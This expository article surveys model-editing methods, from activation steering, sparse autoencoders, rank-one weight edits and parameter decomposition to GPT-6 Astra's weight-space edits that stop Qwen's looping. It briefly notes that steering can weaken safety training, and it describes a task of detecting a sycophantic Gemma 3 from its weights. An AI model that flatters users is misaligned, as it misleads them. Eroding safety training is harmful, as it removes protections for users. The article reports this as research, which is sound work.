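Suppose someone wants a model to give shorter replies. They write one set of prompts to get brief answers and another to get long ones. They run the model on both sets, save the residual stream at one layer, and average the saved vectors within each set. The direction is the average for the brief set minus the average for the long set. The subtraction mostly cancels whatever the two sets share, such as topics and grammar.

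In a residual stream with two dimensions, the averages might be (4, 5) for the brief set and (1, 1) for the long set. Their difference is (3, 4), and dividing it by its length, 5, gives the unit direction u = (0.6, 0.8). A vector's component along u is calculated the same way as a feature's reading in superposition. For (5, 0), it is 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 0 = 3.

To steer the model, the program adds a multiple of u to the residual stream at the chosen layer, usually at every token:

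h′ = h + αu

With α = 2, the vector (5, 0) becomes (6.2, 1.6), and its component along u rises from 3 to 5. A negative α pushes towards long replies. According to *From Weights to Activations* (2026), an early version from 2023 used the difference between the activations for a single pair of prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate", and later averaging over many examples made the directions more robust.

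The strength α is hard to choose. In *A Coin Flip Per Token* (2026), the effect of steering models towards fear or sadness levelled off as α grew, while perplexity and repetition rose sharply. For some concepts, steering works badly at any strength. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) describes earlier work in which adding the direction for certain concepts had the opposite of the intended effect.

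Steering that works may only make certain outputs more likely, without changing what the model is reasoning about. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) describes a way to tell the difference. The researchers trained models to write out, step by step, the state of a simple system with known rules. They then changed the internal representation of one written state without changing the text. The models applied the next rule to the edited state, so this edit changed the computation. The researchers warn that other edits that change behaviour may not work this way.

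### Sparse autoencoders

Subtraction finds a direction only for a concept that someone has already thought of. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) looks for thousands of directions at once, without any labels. It is a small network that learns from the activations at one layer of a larger model. Its encoder turns an activation vector x into a long list of feature strengths, most of them zero. Its decoder holds one direction for each feature, and it rebuilds x by adding up these directions in proportion to the strengths. Training minimizes

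‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (number of active features)

where x̂ is the rebuilt vector and λ sets the penalty for each active feature. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, used SAEs for Gemma 2 9B with about 131,000 features, of which only about ten are active at a time. Someone still has to work out what each feature stands for, usually by having a language model look at the texts that activate it most.

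To edit with an SAE, a program sets one feature's strength to a chosen value and rebuilds the vector. It then adds back x − x̂, the part that the SAE did not capture, and the larger model continues from the result.

In the earlier triangle example, deleting feature A by setting a shared neuron to zero also weakened B. An SAE that has learned the three directions decodes B's activations, (−0.5, 0.87), as B at strength 1 and A at 0, so fixing A at 0 leaves B at strength 1.

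Turning a feature up is riskier. Fixing A at 2 moves the activations to (1.5, 0.87), where the readings are 1.5 for A and 0 for B. The edit hides B completely because the two directions overlap.

The best-known example is Golden Gate Claude, which Anthropic released for a day in May 2024. Anthropic's researchers had found a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet and fixed it at a very high value. The model then brought up the bridge in answers on unrelated subjects, and sometimes described itself as the bridge. This was good evidence that the feature controlled what the model wrote about, but the control was crude. In image models, Goodfire's *Painting with concepts using diffusion model latents* strengthens features in only part of a picture.

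### Building a direction into the weights

A weight edit can have a similar effect to steering without any extra code at run time. If a layer's output is h = Wz, its component along u is uᵀh. Weakening that component by a fraction a means subtracting a·u(uᵀh). Since h = Wz, the subtraction can move into the matrix:

W′ = W − a u uᵀ W

Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026), in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, use this formula, which removes the direction completely when a = 1. Here is an example with u = (0.6, 0.8), a = 0.5 and an input for which the layer used to return (5, 0):

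1. The component along u is 3, as before.
2. Half of that component, as a vector, is 1.5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.9, 1.2).
3. The new output is (5, 0) − (0.9, 1.2) = (4.1, −1.2).
4. The component along u is now 0.6 × 4.1 − 0.8 × 1.2 = 1.5, half of what it was.

The component at right angles to u, along (0.8, −0.6), is 4 both before and after.

This edit and ROME's update are both rank-one changes, but ROME's targets one input and can give it any output, while this one affects every input and changes the output only along u. It also has to be applied to every matrix that writes to the residual stream, or another layer may add the concept back.

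Replacing the minus sign with a plus strengthens the direction, but only where the layer's output already has a component along it, since multiplying zero leaves it at zero. Steering adds the same vector whatever the input, so it can introduce a concept that the output lacks. That vector can't go into W, but *Why Steering Works* (2026) points out that it can go into a layer's bias, a fixed vector that some layers add to their output.

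Glass and colleagues strengthened a direction for brevity in five models with 3 to 14 billion weights. On prompts that asked for a brief summary, the average reply fell from 107.8 tokens to 60.7. They set a separate strength for each layer because using the same strength (a = 1) in every layer had produced degenerate text in early trials.

They then fine-tuned the edited models on ordinary example answers. Three models kept giving short answers, while the other two returned most or all of the way to their old length. Yet in all their experiments, further training reversed less than 1% of the weight edit. Other changes to the weights can evidently bring a habit back, so finding the edit still in the weights doesn't prove that it still works.

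Removing some concepts requires removing more than one direction from a model's activations. In an example from the CS 221M slides, a model predicts "she" after "the nurse said that" and "he" after "the doctor said that". The method in the slides for removing this bias is to train a classifier to predict the pronoun from the activations, remove the direction that the classifier uses, and repeat with a new classifier.

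ProFS, introduced in *Model Editing as a Robust and Denoised variant of DPO* (2024), removes several directions at once to make a model's language less toxic. *A Systematic Study of Training-Free Methods for Trustworthy Large Language Models* (2026) gives its formula as W′ = (I − VVᵀ)W, where the columns of V are the directions. With one column, this is the earlier formula with a = 1. ProFS finds the directions by comparing toxic and non-toxic texts. This comparison also picks up general information about grammar and meaning, so ProFS avoids editing along the average direction that carries it.

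*Steer2Edit* (2026) makes finer edits, using steering directions to change individual components within a layer. In *Self-WSP* (2026), GPT-6 chose the edits to a small model, and the most effective one also removed a direction computed from activations.

### Task vectors

A task vector is the difference between a fine-tuned model's weights and the original weights. Ilharco and colleagues introduced the idea in 2023, according to *BRAINSURGERY* (Barmina, Pirchert and colleagues, 2026). Adding the vector to the original weights gives the fine-tuned model, and subtracting it can suppress an ability. Adding several task vectors to one model can combine abilities without more training.

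The one-neuron layer from the earlier example shows why the results can be unpredictable. Suppose fine-tuning turns it into a sorter by changing one weight from 0 to −1. The task vector is then −1 for that weight and 0 for the others. These are the outputs for the input (8, 2):

| Weights | Output |
|---|---|
| Original | (8, 8) |
| Original plus the task vector | (2, 8) |
| Original plus half the task vector | (5, 8) |
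| Original minus the task vector | (14, 8) |

Adding half the vector gives a result halfway between the two models, but subtracting it produces a number that was in neither the input nor the original output, rather than the opposite of sorting.

Task vectors can also interfere with each other. If one raises a weight by 0.3 and another lowers it by 0.3, adding both leaves the weight where it started, and each task loses a change it may have needed. Yadav and colleagues found in 2023 that such conflicts are one reason simply averaging models often fails.

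A task vector also has the same drawback as the fine-tuning it comes from, since it includes unwanted changes along with the wanted ones.

### How steering compares with prompting and training

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared these methods on 500 concepts, using the 2-billion and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2. Each method had to make the model work a given concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, into its answers to ordinary requests. A language model gave each answer three grades from 0 to 2, for use of the concept, relevance to the request, and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three grades, so a zero on any of them makes the overall score zero.

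| Method | What it changes | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | The input | 0.894 |
| LoReFT | Activations, through a trained edit at several layers | 0.741 |
| Full fine-tuning (smaller model, 20 concepts) | All the weights | 0.676 |
| LoRA | A small set of added weights | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | Activations, along one trained direction | 0.543 |
| Difference of averages | Activations, along one direction | 0.239 |
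| SAE feature | Activations, along one direction | 0.165 |

The difference of averages did poorly here, even though it was among the best methods at detecting whether a text contained a concept. Choosing SAE features for their ability to detect concepts made them much better detectors but slightly worse for steering (0.157). Wang and Veitch also found, in their work on truthfulness, that good detection did not guarantee control.

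The SAE result was partly a labelling problem. Jørgensen and Hansen matched features to the topic tags on Stack Exchange forums and chose a separate strength for each feature. On several forums, the features scored about as well as AxBench's LoRA, though below prompting. However, they kept only the 50 best matches, so someone who wants to steer a particular concept may not find as good a feature. The researchers call feature steering a form of "controlled damage" and see more use for it in research than in products.

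The damage shows up clearly on unrelated tasks. Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Performance Gap*, asked models to answer exam questions from MMLU while being, for instance, funny, formal or empathetic. They compared a plain request for the style with Auto Steer, a tool from the company Goodfire that chooses SAE features automatically:

| Model and method | Style (0–5) | Coherence (1–5) | Correct answers |
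|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, prompting | 2.98 | 4.62 | 66.2% |
| Llama 8B, Auto Steer | 3.34 | 2.24 | 46.3% |
| Llama 70B, prompting | 3.11 | 4.95 | 86.9% |
| Llama 70B, Auto Steer | 3.57 | 3.89 | 73.4% |

Auto Steer produced more of the style, but with a large loss of accuracy. Steering the smaller model to be humorous cut its accuracy to 32.2%, while steering it to be concise left accuracy at 60.8%.

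Trained edits do better. *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (2026) reports that trained activation edits came within 0.2 to 0.9% of full fine-tuning's accuracy while training only 0.04% of the parameters. Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) suggest in *Steer Like the LLM* that simple steering also falls short because it pushes equally hard at every token, whereas a prompt changes the activations strongly at some tokens and barely at others. Their method, PSR, learns from prompted runs how hard to push at each token and compared well with prompting on AxBench.

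A broader test in October 2026 was less favourable. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, tested 23 methods on the same two Gemma models and also measured knowledge, mathematics, bias and other side effects. No activation steering method had a stronger effect than prompting without also doing more damage overall. These are some of the results for the smaller model, as changes on AxBench's 0–2 scales:

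| Method | Gain in concept | Loss of relevance | Loss of fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| LoRA | 1.08 | 0.30 | 0.03 |
| Full fine-tuning (13 concepts) | 1.17 | 0.68 | 0.10 |
| PSR at all layers | 1.31 | 0.48 | 0.07 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.21 |
| Difference of averages | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.26 |

PSR had the largest effect in this table, but across eleven measures of side effects it made the model worse by an average of 11% of each measure's range.

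So a prompt is usually the better tool for a concept that is easy to describe. This is partly because developers train these models to follow instructions, and the tests require something that an instruction can state. The results are weaker evidence about habits that prompts fail to control, and both Gemma models are small and date from 2024. Users can also adjust the strength of steering, which they can't do with an ordinary prompt.

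### Side effects on other habits

Changing one habit often changes many others. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) steered three models with 4 to 12 billion weights and scored them on 67 behaviours. Steering one behaviour significantly changed about 22 to 33 others on average. The typical change was 0.20 to 0.25 points on a four-point scale, compared with about 0.007 when steering in random directions.

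Most of the variation followed a single pattern, in which the model became more elaborate or more terse overall. Someone who steers a model towards taking more initiative may therefore also get longer explanations. The same operations can also weaken a model's safety training, even when that isn't the goal.

How closely two directions align only partly predicts the side effects of steering, explaining at most 23% of the variation in Ong and colleagues' tests. One reason is that side effects aren't symmetric. In Gemma 3 4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. The similarity between two directions is the same whichever one is used for steering, so it can't predict both effects.

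Methods that intervene only under certain conditions can fail too. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), one such method steered Llama 3.3 70B towards compassion with little loss of ability, but steering towards honesty lowered the model's MMLU score by 16 points. The method was meant to correct only text that looked dishonest, but it also classified neutral text as dishonest and steered that.

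Ong and colleagues got better predictions by estimating how steering the model at one layer would change the activations a few layers later, using only runs of the unsteered model. In 68 to 78% of cases, this correctly predicted whether a major side effect would strengthen or weaken the other behaviour. The remaining cases could be found only by running the edited model.

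## Splitting the weights into parts that can be edited separately

Parameter decomposition tries to work out what all the parts of a weight matrix do before anyone edits it, a step that ROME and the steering edits skip. It splits each matrix into a sum of simple pieces, called parameter subcomponents, and aims for a split in which only a few pieces matter for any one input. If a piece does one recognisable job, such as closing brackets, someone could delete or change it without changing the others.

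### One matrix, many splits

Like ROME's update, each subcomponent is a rank-one matrix, the product of a column u and a row vᵀ. It takes the dot product of the input with v and adds that multiple of u to the output, so it responds only to the input's component along v and changes the output only along u.

The difficulty is that any larger matrix splits in endlessly many ways. Here are two splits of the 2-by-2 identity matrix:

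| | First piece | Second piece |
|---|---|---|
| Split A | rows (1, 0) and (0, 0) | rows (0, 0) and (0, 1) |
| Split B | rows (0.36, 0.48) and (0.48, 0.64) | rows (0.64, −0.48) and (−0.48, 0.36) |

The two pieces in each split add up to the identity matrix. Each piece reads and writes along a single direction, which is (1, 0) or (0, 1) in split A and (0.6, 0.8) or (0.8, −0.6) in split B. For the input (5, 0), split A needs only its first piece, because the second returns zero. Split B needs both, which return (1.8, 2.4) and (3.2, −2.4). For the input (3, 4), split B needs only its first piece, while split A needs both.

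The weights alone therefore don't determine the split, but the inputs can help us choose one. If a network only receives inputs like (5, 0) and (0, 5), split A describes it better. If its inputs point in every direction, neither split is better, and deleting one piece of either has no clear meaning. A split can also have more pieces than the matrix has rows or columns, and it must if the layer holds features in superposition.

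### From APD to VPD

This idea has three main versions. In attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD, early 2025), each piece was as large as the whole network, which took a lot of memory. Stochastic parameter decomposition (SPD, later in 2025) switched to rank-one pieces and tested them by shrinking random combinations. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) introduced adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), which also searches for the combinations that do the most damage.

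In VPD, an extra network reads the model's activations and gives each subcomponent a causal importance g, between 0 and 1, at each token. An importance of 0 means that removing the subcomponent there shouldn't affect the model's output, and 1 means that it has to stay. The program then runs the model with altered matrices:

W′ = m₁u₁v₁ᵀ + m₂u₂v₂ᵀ + … + mΔ

Each subcomponent's multiplier can be anything from its g up to 1. Here Δ is a remainder that holds whatever the subcomponents miss, and its multiplier m can be anything from 0 to 1. Training adjusts the subcomponents and the extra network together to keep five things small:

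- the change in the model's output when the multipliers are random
- the change when a search picks the most damaging multipliers
- the total causal importance, so that each token needs few subcomponents
- an extra penalty for subcomponents that matter at many tokens
- the size of the remainder

The extra penalty discourages subcomponents that do two unrelated jobs. If a subcomponent is fully important at n tokens in a batch, the penalty is proportional to n × log₂(1 + n). Before the constant factor, the penalty is 25.4 for one subcomponent that handles eight tokens and 18.6 in total for two that handle four each, so splitting the tokens between two subcomponents lowers it.

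### Why random tests aren't enough

Random tests already rule out some false splits. Suppose someone splits the identity matrix into one piece for every input direction, adds a remainder so that everything still sums to the identity, and marks only the matching piece as important for each input. For the input (1, 0), the piece along (1, 0) alone gives the right output. But if a test also switches on the piece along (0.6, 0.8), the output becomes (1.36, 0.48) instead of (1, 0). Without such tests, training could produce a lookup table that reproduces every output but doesn't reflect how the network computes it.

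Random tests can still miss damage that depends on removing a particular combination of subcomponents. Suppose that, of 100 supposedly unimportant subcomponents, 50 each add 0.1 to some output and 50 each subtract 0.1. The output is the same whether all are on or all are off. Random multipliers typically shift it by about 0.3, but a search can find the combination that keeps the first 50 and drops the rest, which shifts it by 5. This matters for editing because a person who deletes subcomponents doesn't choose them at random.

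The difference also appears in a small language model that Bushnaq and colleagues studied. After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586, and they found six subcomponents that seemed to explain this. With those six on and the others set at random, the probability rose to 0.969, but it fell below 0.0005 when a search chose the settings of the others. When they included the search in selecting subcomponents, they got a set of 150 instead of six, and the search could still lower the probability to 0.443.

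A split can't reasonably be expected to withstand every such search, because the search can exploit many tiny effects that are only noise. Bushnaq and colleagues don't know how much resistance is enough, and suggest judging a split's resistance against the deletions people are likely to make in practice.

### A language model in 10,000 pieces

The model has four layers and 67 million weights. Bushnaq and colleagues split 24 of its matrices, which hold about 28 million of those weights, but not the ones that turn tokens into vectors and back. They allowed 38,912 subcomponents, but 9,972 remained in use after training. Each token requires 205 of these on average, or about 2%.

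The model's average error in predicting the next token shows how much performance it keeps after the split. The last column gives the fraction of the original training compute that would have produced a model as good as the split one.

| What runs | Prediction error | Equivalent training |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents, no remainder | 2.72 | 82% |
| Unimportant subcomponents shrunk at random | 2.84 | 27% |
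| Only subcomponents with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
| Only subcomponents with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

The subcomponents together nearly reproduce the model, but the few that the method marks as important for each token leave out much of what the model learned. The split also fails under a long enough search. The KL divergence, which is zero when two models give identical probabilities, was 0.83 after 20 steps of searching and 40.2 after 320. Setting all the matrices to zero gave 67.2.

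Many subcomponents are active on text of a recognisable kind. In an intruder test, a language model is given several examples on which a subcomponent is active and one on which it isn't, and has to pick the odd one out. When Bushnaq and colleagues ignored very low importances, VPD did about as well on this test as comparable methods that decompose activations. Allowing up to eight times as many subcomponents hardly changed the number in use, so VPD doesn't seem to keep dividing general subcomponents into narrower ones.

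The results for attention layers are more novel. In these layers, one matrix turns the current position into a query vector and another turns each earlier position into a key vector (unrelated to ROME's keys). Positions whose keys match the query get more attention. Researchers have usually studied attention heads one at a time.

VPD found one query subcomponent that works with one key subcomponent to direct attention to recent tokens in several heads. Deleting the query subcomponent greatly reduced this attention in every head that had shown it strongly, so deleting one head would have removed only part of the behaviour. Another query subcomponent responds to verbs such as "is" and "seems". It pairs with key subcomponents for "it" and "there" to detect phrases such as "there are", but it often links a verb to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence.

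### Edits by hand

The simplest edit is to delete a subcomponent. In the princess sentence, deleting one from the last attention layer made "his" the model's top prediction. For the text "<u,v", the model gave the closing bracket ">" a probability of 0.547. Deleting one subcomponent lowered this to 0.158, deleting a different one lowered it to 0.243, and deleting both lowered it to 0.046. The model then favoured other symbols such as ")", which suggests that it still detected an open bracket but not which kind. Each result comes from a single prompt, so it doesn't show how much the deletions affect the model's output on other text.

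Bushnaq and colleagues tested one edit more thoroughly. They wanted the model to complete every emoticon as a surprised face, such as ":o". The model can't output "o" after every colon, because colons have many other uses. The researchers found six subcomponents in one MLP matrix that are active on the first character of an emoticon. They chose one and replaced its write direction with the direction that makes "o" more likely, leaving its read direction unchanged. The edit needed no training.

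They compared the hand edit with LoRA adapters on the same matrix, trained to write "o" after the same characters and otherwise leave the model's predictions alone. Adapters trained on ten examples balanced these two goals better than the hand edit on the 20 tokens either side of an emoticon, but worse across the whole dataset. Adapters trained on 947 examples did better in both cases. Bushnaq and colleagues call the emoticon example "cherry picked", since they chose it because the model had a few subcomponents just for emoticons. Goodfire's *Paper Summary* also acknowledges a performance gap. The hand edit has the advantage that a person can see what it changes, which may be useful when there are few training examples.

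### Removing German with one number

A later hackathon project at Goodfire used the same subcomponents to remove the same model's ability to predict German text while keeping its English. The researcher trained only a multiplier for each of the 16 subcomponents that seemed most relevant, instead of rewriting a subcomponent. Most of the 16 had automatic labels that mentioned foreign languages in general, and only one had a label that mentioned German alone. Training just that subcomponent's multiplier worked better than training all 16.

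This method needed as few as four German training tokens to reduce the model's German to random guessing, with little harm to its English. LoRA adapters needed 32 tokens to do the same. The most successful runs gave the subcomponent a negative multiplier, which reverses its effect.

The training was supposed to protect everything except German, but the data used for this was mistakenly all English. As a side effect, the adapters badly damaged the model's French, Spanish and Italian. An adapter restricted to the same matrix as the single multiplier still damaged all three, so choosing the right matrix wasn't enough to prevent this damage. The multiplier left French and Spanish almost untouched but damaged Italian, because the subcomponent labelled "German" was also active on some Italian text.

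The comparison of training data isn't quite fair, because the decomposition and labelling had already used plenty of German text. A multiplier can only strengthen, weaken or reverse what the model has already learned. The project was short and exploratory, used a model that writes barely coherent text in any language, and did not compare the method with sparse autoencoders or steering.

### Splitting only the relevant part

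In *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026) reduced the computation needed for decomposition by decomposing only what a model uses for chosen inputs. The rest of each matrix stays in one large remainder. They also trained on ordinary text, with the remainder fully on, so that the subcomponents interfere with it as little as possible.

The researchers first extracted the parts of the 67-million-weight model that it uses for CSS, the code that sets the appearance of web pages. This took about 7% of the computation of the full decomposition and produced 1,638 subcomponents. A model made only of these subcomponents predicted CSS roughly as the original did, but failed on other languages.

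They then edited a larger model, with 12 layers and 85 million weights outside the token matrices. The model had memorised two common Python lines, "import numpy as np" and "import pandas as pd". The decomposition found 248 subcomponents for these lines. Deleting the subcomponents specific to one line removed the model's ability to complete that line, while the KL divergence on other text stayed below 0.01. When Vigouroux and Sharkey decomposed the model using only the two lines and no ordinary text, every deletion had heavy side effects.

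Next they swapped the write directions of two pairs of subcomponents, rescaling them to match. The model then completed "import numpy as" with "pd" and "import pandas as" with "np". Its predictions on most other text hardly changed, even where it would have predicted "np" or "pd" for another reason. This is the cleanest subcomponent edit so far, and it is better evidence than a deletion because swaps were not tested during training. But memorised three-word prompts are an easy case, and Vigouroux and Sharkey expect knowledge about the world to be harder to edit.

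Two full VPD runs on the same model, from different random starting points, found subcomponents whose directions matched only partly, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.5 (1 would be identical). The identity example helps explain this remaining weakness, because when a job needs two or more subcomponents at once, their sum matters but how it is split between them is arbitrary. The targeted runs on the two Python lines agreed much better, especially on read directions.

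A model may also have two mechanisms for the same job. The decomposition is trained to use few subcomponents, so it can leave the second mechanism in the remainder. Vigouroux and Sharkey built a small model with a deliberate backup mechanism, and the decomposition missed much of it. They found early signs of the same problem for CSS, but not for the Python lines. If an edit meant to erase a fact misses a backup, the backup could restore the fact.

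### Is the method ready for larger models?

When VPD came out in May 2026, its developers described parameter decomposition as more or less ready to apply to models people care about. Goodfire was more cautious in its summary, saying that scaling up will probably require further changes to the technique. The evidence since then supports Goodfire's caution.

Scale is one obstacle. Vigouroux and Sharkey estimate that reaching the largest language models would require scaling up by several orders of magnitude, with no known right answer to guide the work. Their targeted method helps when someone already knows which inputs matter, but it doesn't provide the complete view a user would need to browse a whole model.

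The labels can also be incomplete. Nobody can read 10,000 subcomponents by hand, so language models write the labels, and Bushnaq and colleagues found several that missed part of what a subcomponent does. The damage to Italian shows how an edit that relies on such a label can cause side effects. A larger model would probably have far more subcomponents to label, and some may have functions that are harder to describe than closing a bracket.

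VPD did badly in the main test on larger models. In *Weights Read and Write Features*, Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) applied it to one matrix in each of three models and compared it with their own method, ASPD. Each ASPD subcomponent switches on with one feature in the activations, much like a feature in a sparse autoencoder. Training compares the matrix's output with the original output, rather than measuring the effect on the model's final answer.

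The table shows results for the two larger models. "Edit focus" is how much deleting subcomponents changed a chosen feature compared with other features, divided by the same measure for random deletions. A score of 1 is no better than random.

| | Intruder test, Gemma 2 2B | Intruder test, Qwen3 8B | Edit focus, Gemma 2 2B | Edit focus, Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 20% | 20% | 1 | 1 |
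| VPD | 20% | 22% | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| ASPD | 62% | 57% | 2.7 | 6.7 |

Cao and colleagues had a stake in the outcome, and they ran VPD on much larger models than the one its developers had tuned it for. Someone with more experience of the method might get better results. But even on GPT-2 small, which is not much larger than the models on which editing by subcomponent had worked, VPD's edit focus (0.9) was no better than random.

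ASPD's scores suggest that useful subcomponents exist in models with billions of weights. However, ASPD leaves out VPD's loss terms for independent ablations, and the edit scores measure changes in the model's internal features rather than in its answers. Nobody has yet split a whole model of that size and shown that a user can pick out one subcomponent, change it and get the intended behaviour.

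## Letting a language model read and rewrite weights

Language models already label parameter subcomponents. In weight-space programming, a language model inspects a network's weights, works out by reasoning what to change, and writes the new values, without any gradient training. Takehi, Teoh and colleagues introduced the term in *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming* (November 2026). They had OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, one of the strongest language models available, edit a much smaller model, whose score on a mathematics test rose from 7.9% to 48.1%. They predict that language models will soon optimise the weights of neural networks in this way.

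### Ten tasks and two ways of working

The mathematics result was one of ten that Takehi and colleagues reported. The table follows a list in Honnibal's *The 'Astra can read and write weights to improve Qwen' post* (2026) and takes some results from Maier's *Weight-Space Programming* (2026). A forward pass here means running the network on one batch of inputs, such as a set of practice problems.

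| Task | Weights in the network | What Astra worked with | Forward passes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name the game a network plays | 17,000 | Raw weights | None | 4 of 4 right |
| Name the shape a network draws | 24,000 | Raw weights | None | 3 of 3 right |
| Name the language a small text model learned, and find its copying heads | 7.2 million | Python | None | 3 of 3 right |
| Repair a stuck car controller | 172,000 | Raw weights and one recorded failure | None | Success rose from 0% to 100% |
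| Write networks for three simple video games | 20,000 | No tools; weights start at zero | None | Beat a well-trained network on one game |
| Write a network for 9×9 Go | 1.5 million | Python | 0 to 50 | Beat trained networks when given 50 passes |
| Pick the sycophantic version of Gemma 3 | 270 million | Python | None | Failed |
| The same, with attention patterns visible | 270 million | Python | Up to 16 texts | 3 of 3 right |
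| Improve Qwen3.5-0.8B at mathematics | 800 million | Python | 50 | Score rose from 7.9% to 48.1% |
| Improve Gemma 3 at mathematics | 270 million | Python | 50 | Score rose from 6.8% to at most 7.7% |

Honnibal objects that the MIT post treats two different techniques as one. Astra read raw weights without tools in only three tasks, on networks of at most 172,000 weights. For every language model, it wrote Python programs to analyse the weights, and for Qwen it could also run the model to check whether an edit had helped. The table supports the objection and contains no evidence that Astra can understand a language model by reading its raw weights.

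The raw-weight tasks were also easier than they sound. In the game networks, each first-layer weight connects directly to one cell of the game's grid, and the prompt labelled the inputs by role, such as "agent" or "moving objects". Goedecke (2026), in *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights*, turned those weights into heatmaps with three lines of Python. The Breakout heatmap shows the agent as a line along the bottom, where the player's paddle moves, and the Pac-Man heatmap shows the maze. Astra did this arithmetic without running code, which is well beyond what a person could do mentally, but the analysis is simple. Maier similarly notes that the last layer of the shape-drawing networks connects to pixels, so its weights already look much like the picture.

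This kind of reading doesn't require a frontier model. Willison (2026), in *Qwen 3.8 27B on my laptop can interpret model weights, too*, gave the same prompts to an open model with 27 billion weights. The model correctly named Breakout, Pong and Pac-Man, taking between 46 and 65 minutes for each, and was still working on the less famous Freeway when Willison published the results. Willison replicated only the game-naming task.

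Astra's results on text models were weaker. Given three small models with their first and last layers removed, it identified which of three languages each had learned, but its stated confidence was only 48 to 62%. It found every attention head that copies earlier text, with no false positives, using a method that Elhage and colleagues had published years before. Astra also had to say which of two versions of Gemma 3 was sycophantic, meaning too ready to agree with users. It failed in all four attempts from the weights alone. Once it could see which words the attention layers linked, it chose correctly for all three pairs, which guessing would achieve one time in eight.

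### How Astra stopped Qwen's loops

Qwen3.5-0.8B is a small open model that can write out its reasoning before it answers. In this "thinking" mode it often repeats the same few lines until it runs out of room. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, 93% of its answers reached the limit of 32,768 tokens. The edit went roughly like this:

1. Astra read Qwen's answers to practice problems and confirmed that looping was the main fault. The prompt had named looping as a possible problem, and Qwen's own documentation warns about it.
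2. It wrote four pairs of short texts, with and without repetition, and used the difference between Qwen's activations on them to build a direction for looping.
3. It chose 64 neurons in the MLP layer of each of two blocks, numbers 15 and 19. Each neuron has 1,024 outgoing weights, which makes 2 × 64 × 1,024 = 131,072 weights, or 0.016% of the model.
4. It subtracted the looping direction from those outgoing weights, in amounts that it settled by testing on practice problems.

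Step 4 subtracts the looping direction from the chosen neurons' outgoing weights, whereas the projection formula weakens whatever a layer writes along a direction. Suppose the looping direction is u = (0.6, 0.8) and a neuron has outgoing weights (1, 1). When its activation is 2, the neuron adds (2, 2) to the residual stream. Subtracting u from its weights leaves (0.4, 0.2), so the neuron now adds (0.8, 0.4), a change of −2u. The edit therefore shifts the residual stream away from the looping direction in proportion to how active the chosen neurons are, and has no effect when their activation is 0.

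Barry (2026), in *Can a Linear Program Do Weight-Space Programming?*, reports that the search takes about eight hours and 28 forward passes, and gives these scores. GSM8K consists of school-level word problems, and IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions about the form of its answer.

| | MATH-500 | GSM8K | IFEval | Answers reaching the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited Qwen | 7.9% | 13.8% | 21.0% | 93.0% |
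| After Astra's edit | 48.1% | 67.1% | 62.3% | 33.1% |

The measurements are reliable. Takehi and colleagues released every prompt, reply and program from their experiments. Maier reports that an engineer at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, used those logs to rebuild the edited model and repeat the evaluation. Anyone can compare the two versions in a web browser with TabbyML's *Weight-Space Playground*.

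### Removing an obstacle or adding an ability

Qwen could probably solve most of these problems before Astra's edit raised its mathematics score sixfold. Its thinking mode is off by default, and in that setting the unedited model scores 44 to 52% under the same length limit, according to Novaknown's *GPT-6 Astra's 6x Math Gain on Qwen Was a Fix* (2026), which cites an independent re-run. So the edit brought the thinking mode about level with the default setting. Takehi and colleagues claim only that the edit removed an obstacle that was hiding an ability.

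The test on Gemma 3 supports this reading. Gemma 3 rarely loops, so Astra had little looping to fix, and its edits barely changed the score. But Gemma 3 is also a third of Qwen's size and scored only 6.8% before editing, so the test shows that Astra couldn't teach mathematics to a very weak model, which any small edit would struggle to do.

Astra added abilities to the small networks. The car controller had to back the car up before jumping a ramp, and it failed in all 256 recorded attempts. Astra read the controller's weights and a record of one failure, then changed 3.5% of the weights in a single try. After the edit, the car succeeded in all 1,024 test runs.

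Astra wrote whole networks from scratch instead of editing trained ones. Its Breakout network scored 517 points, against 25 for a network trained by trial and error for 500 million steps. Astra scored 53 on Asterix, against 55 for the trained network, and 53 on Seaquest, against 89. Its Go network won 70 to 79% of games against a trained network of the same size when Astra had 50 forward passes to test its work, and 26 to 43% when it had none.

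For these games, Astra first designed a program and then translated it into weights. In Breakout, the program works out where the ball will land and moves the paddle there. Maier says the obvious comparison with the same program written as ordinary code is missing. The approach also needs a rule that someone can state in full. Backing up before a ramp is one, but nobody knows how to write down the skills that would make a language model better at mathematics.

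### Simpler ways to make the same edit

The MIT post says Astra's skill with weights is well beyond what its researchers would expect from humans. Goedecke disagrees and says a competent researcher would have fixed Qwen the same way, by comparing activations on looping and normal text and then trimming the weights that contribute most to the difference.

Later work on the Qwen edit largely supports Goedecke. Wang, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *A closer look at “Sparks of Weight-Space Programming”*, show that the edit is a form of activation steering whose strength depends on the current activations. They kept Astra's direction, trained a second vector to set the strength, and got better results than Astra had. They also found that building the direction from short invented texts, as Astra did, worked much better than building it from Qwen's real answers.

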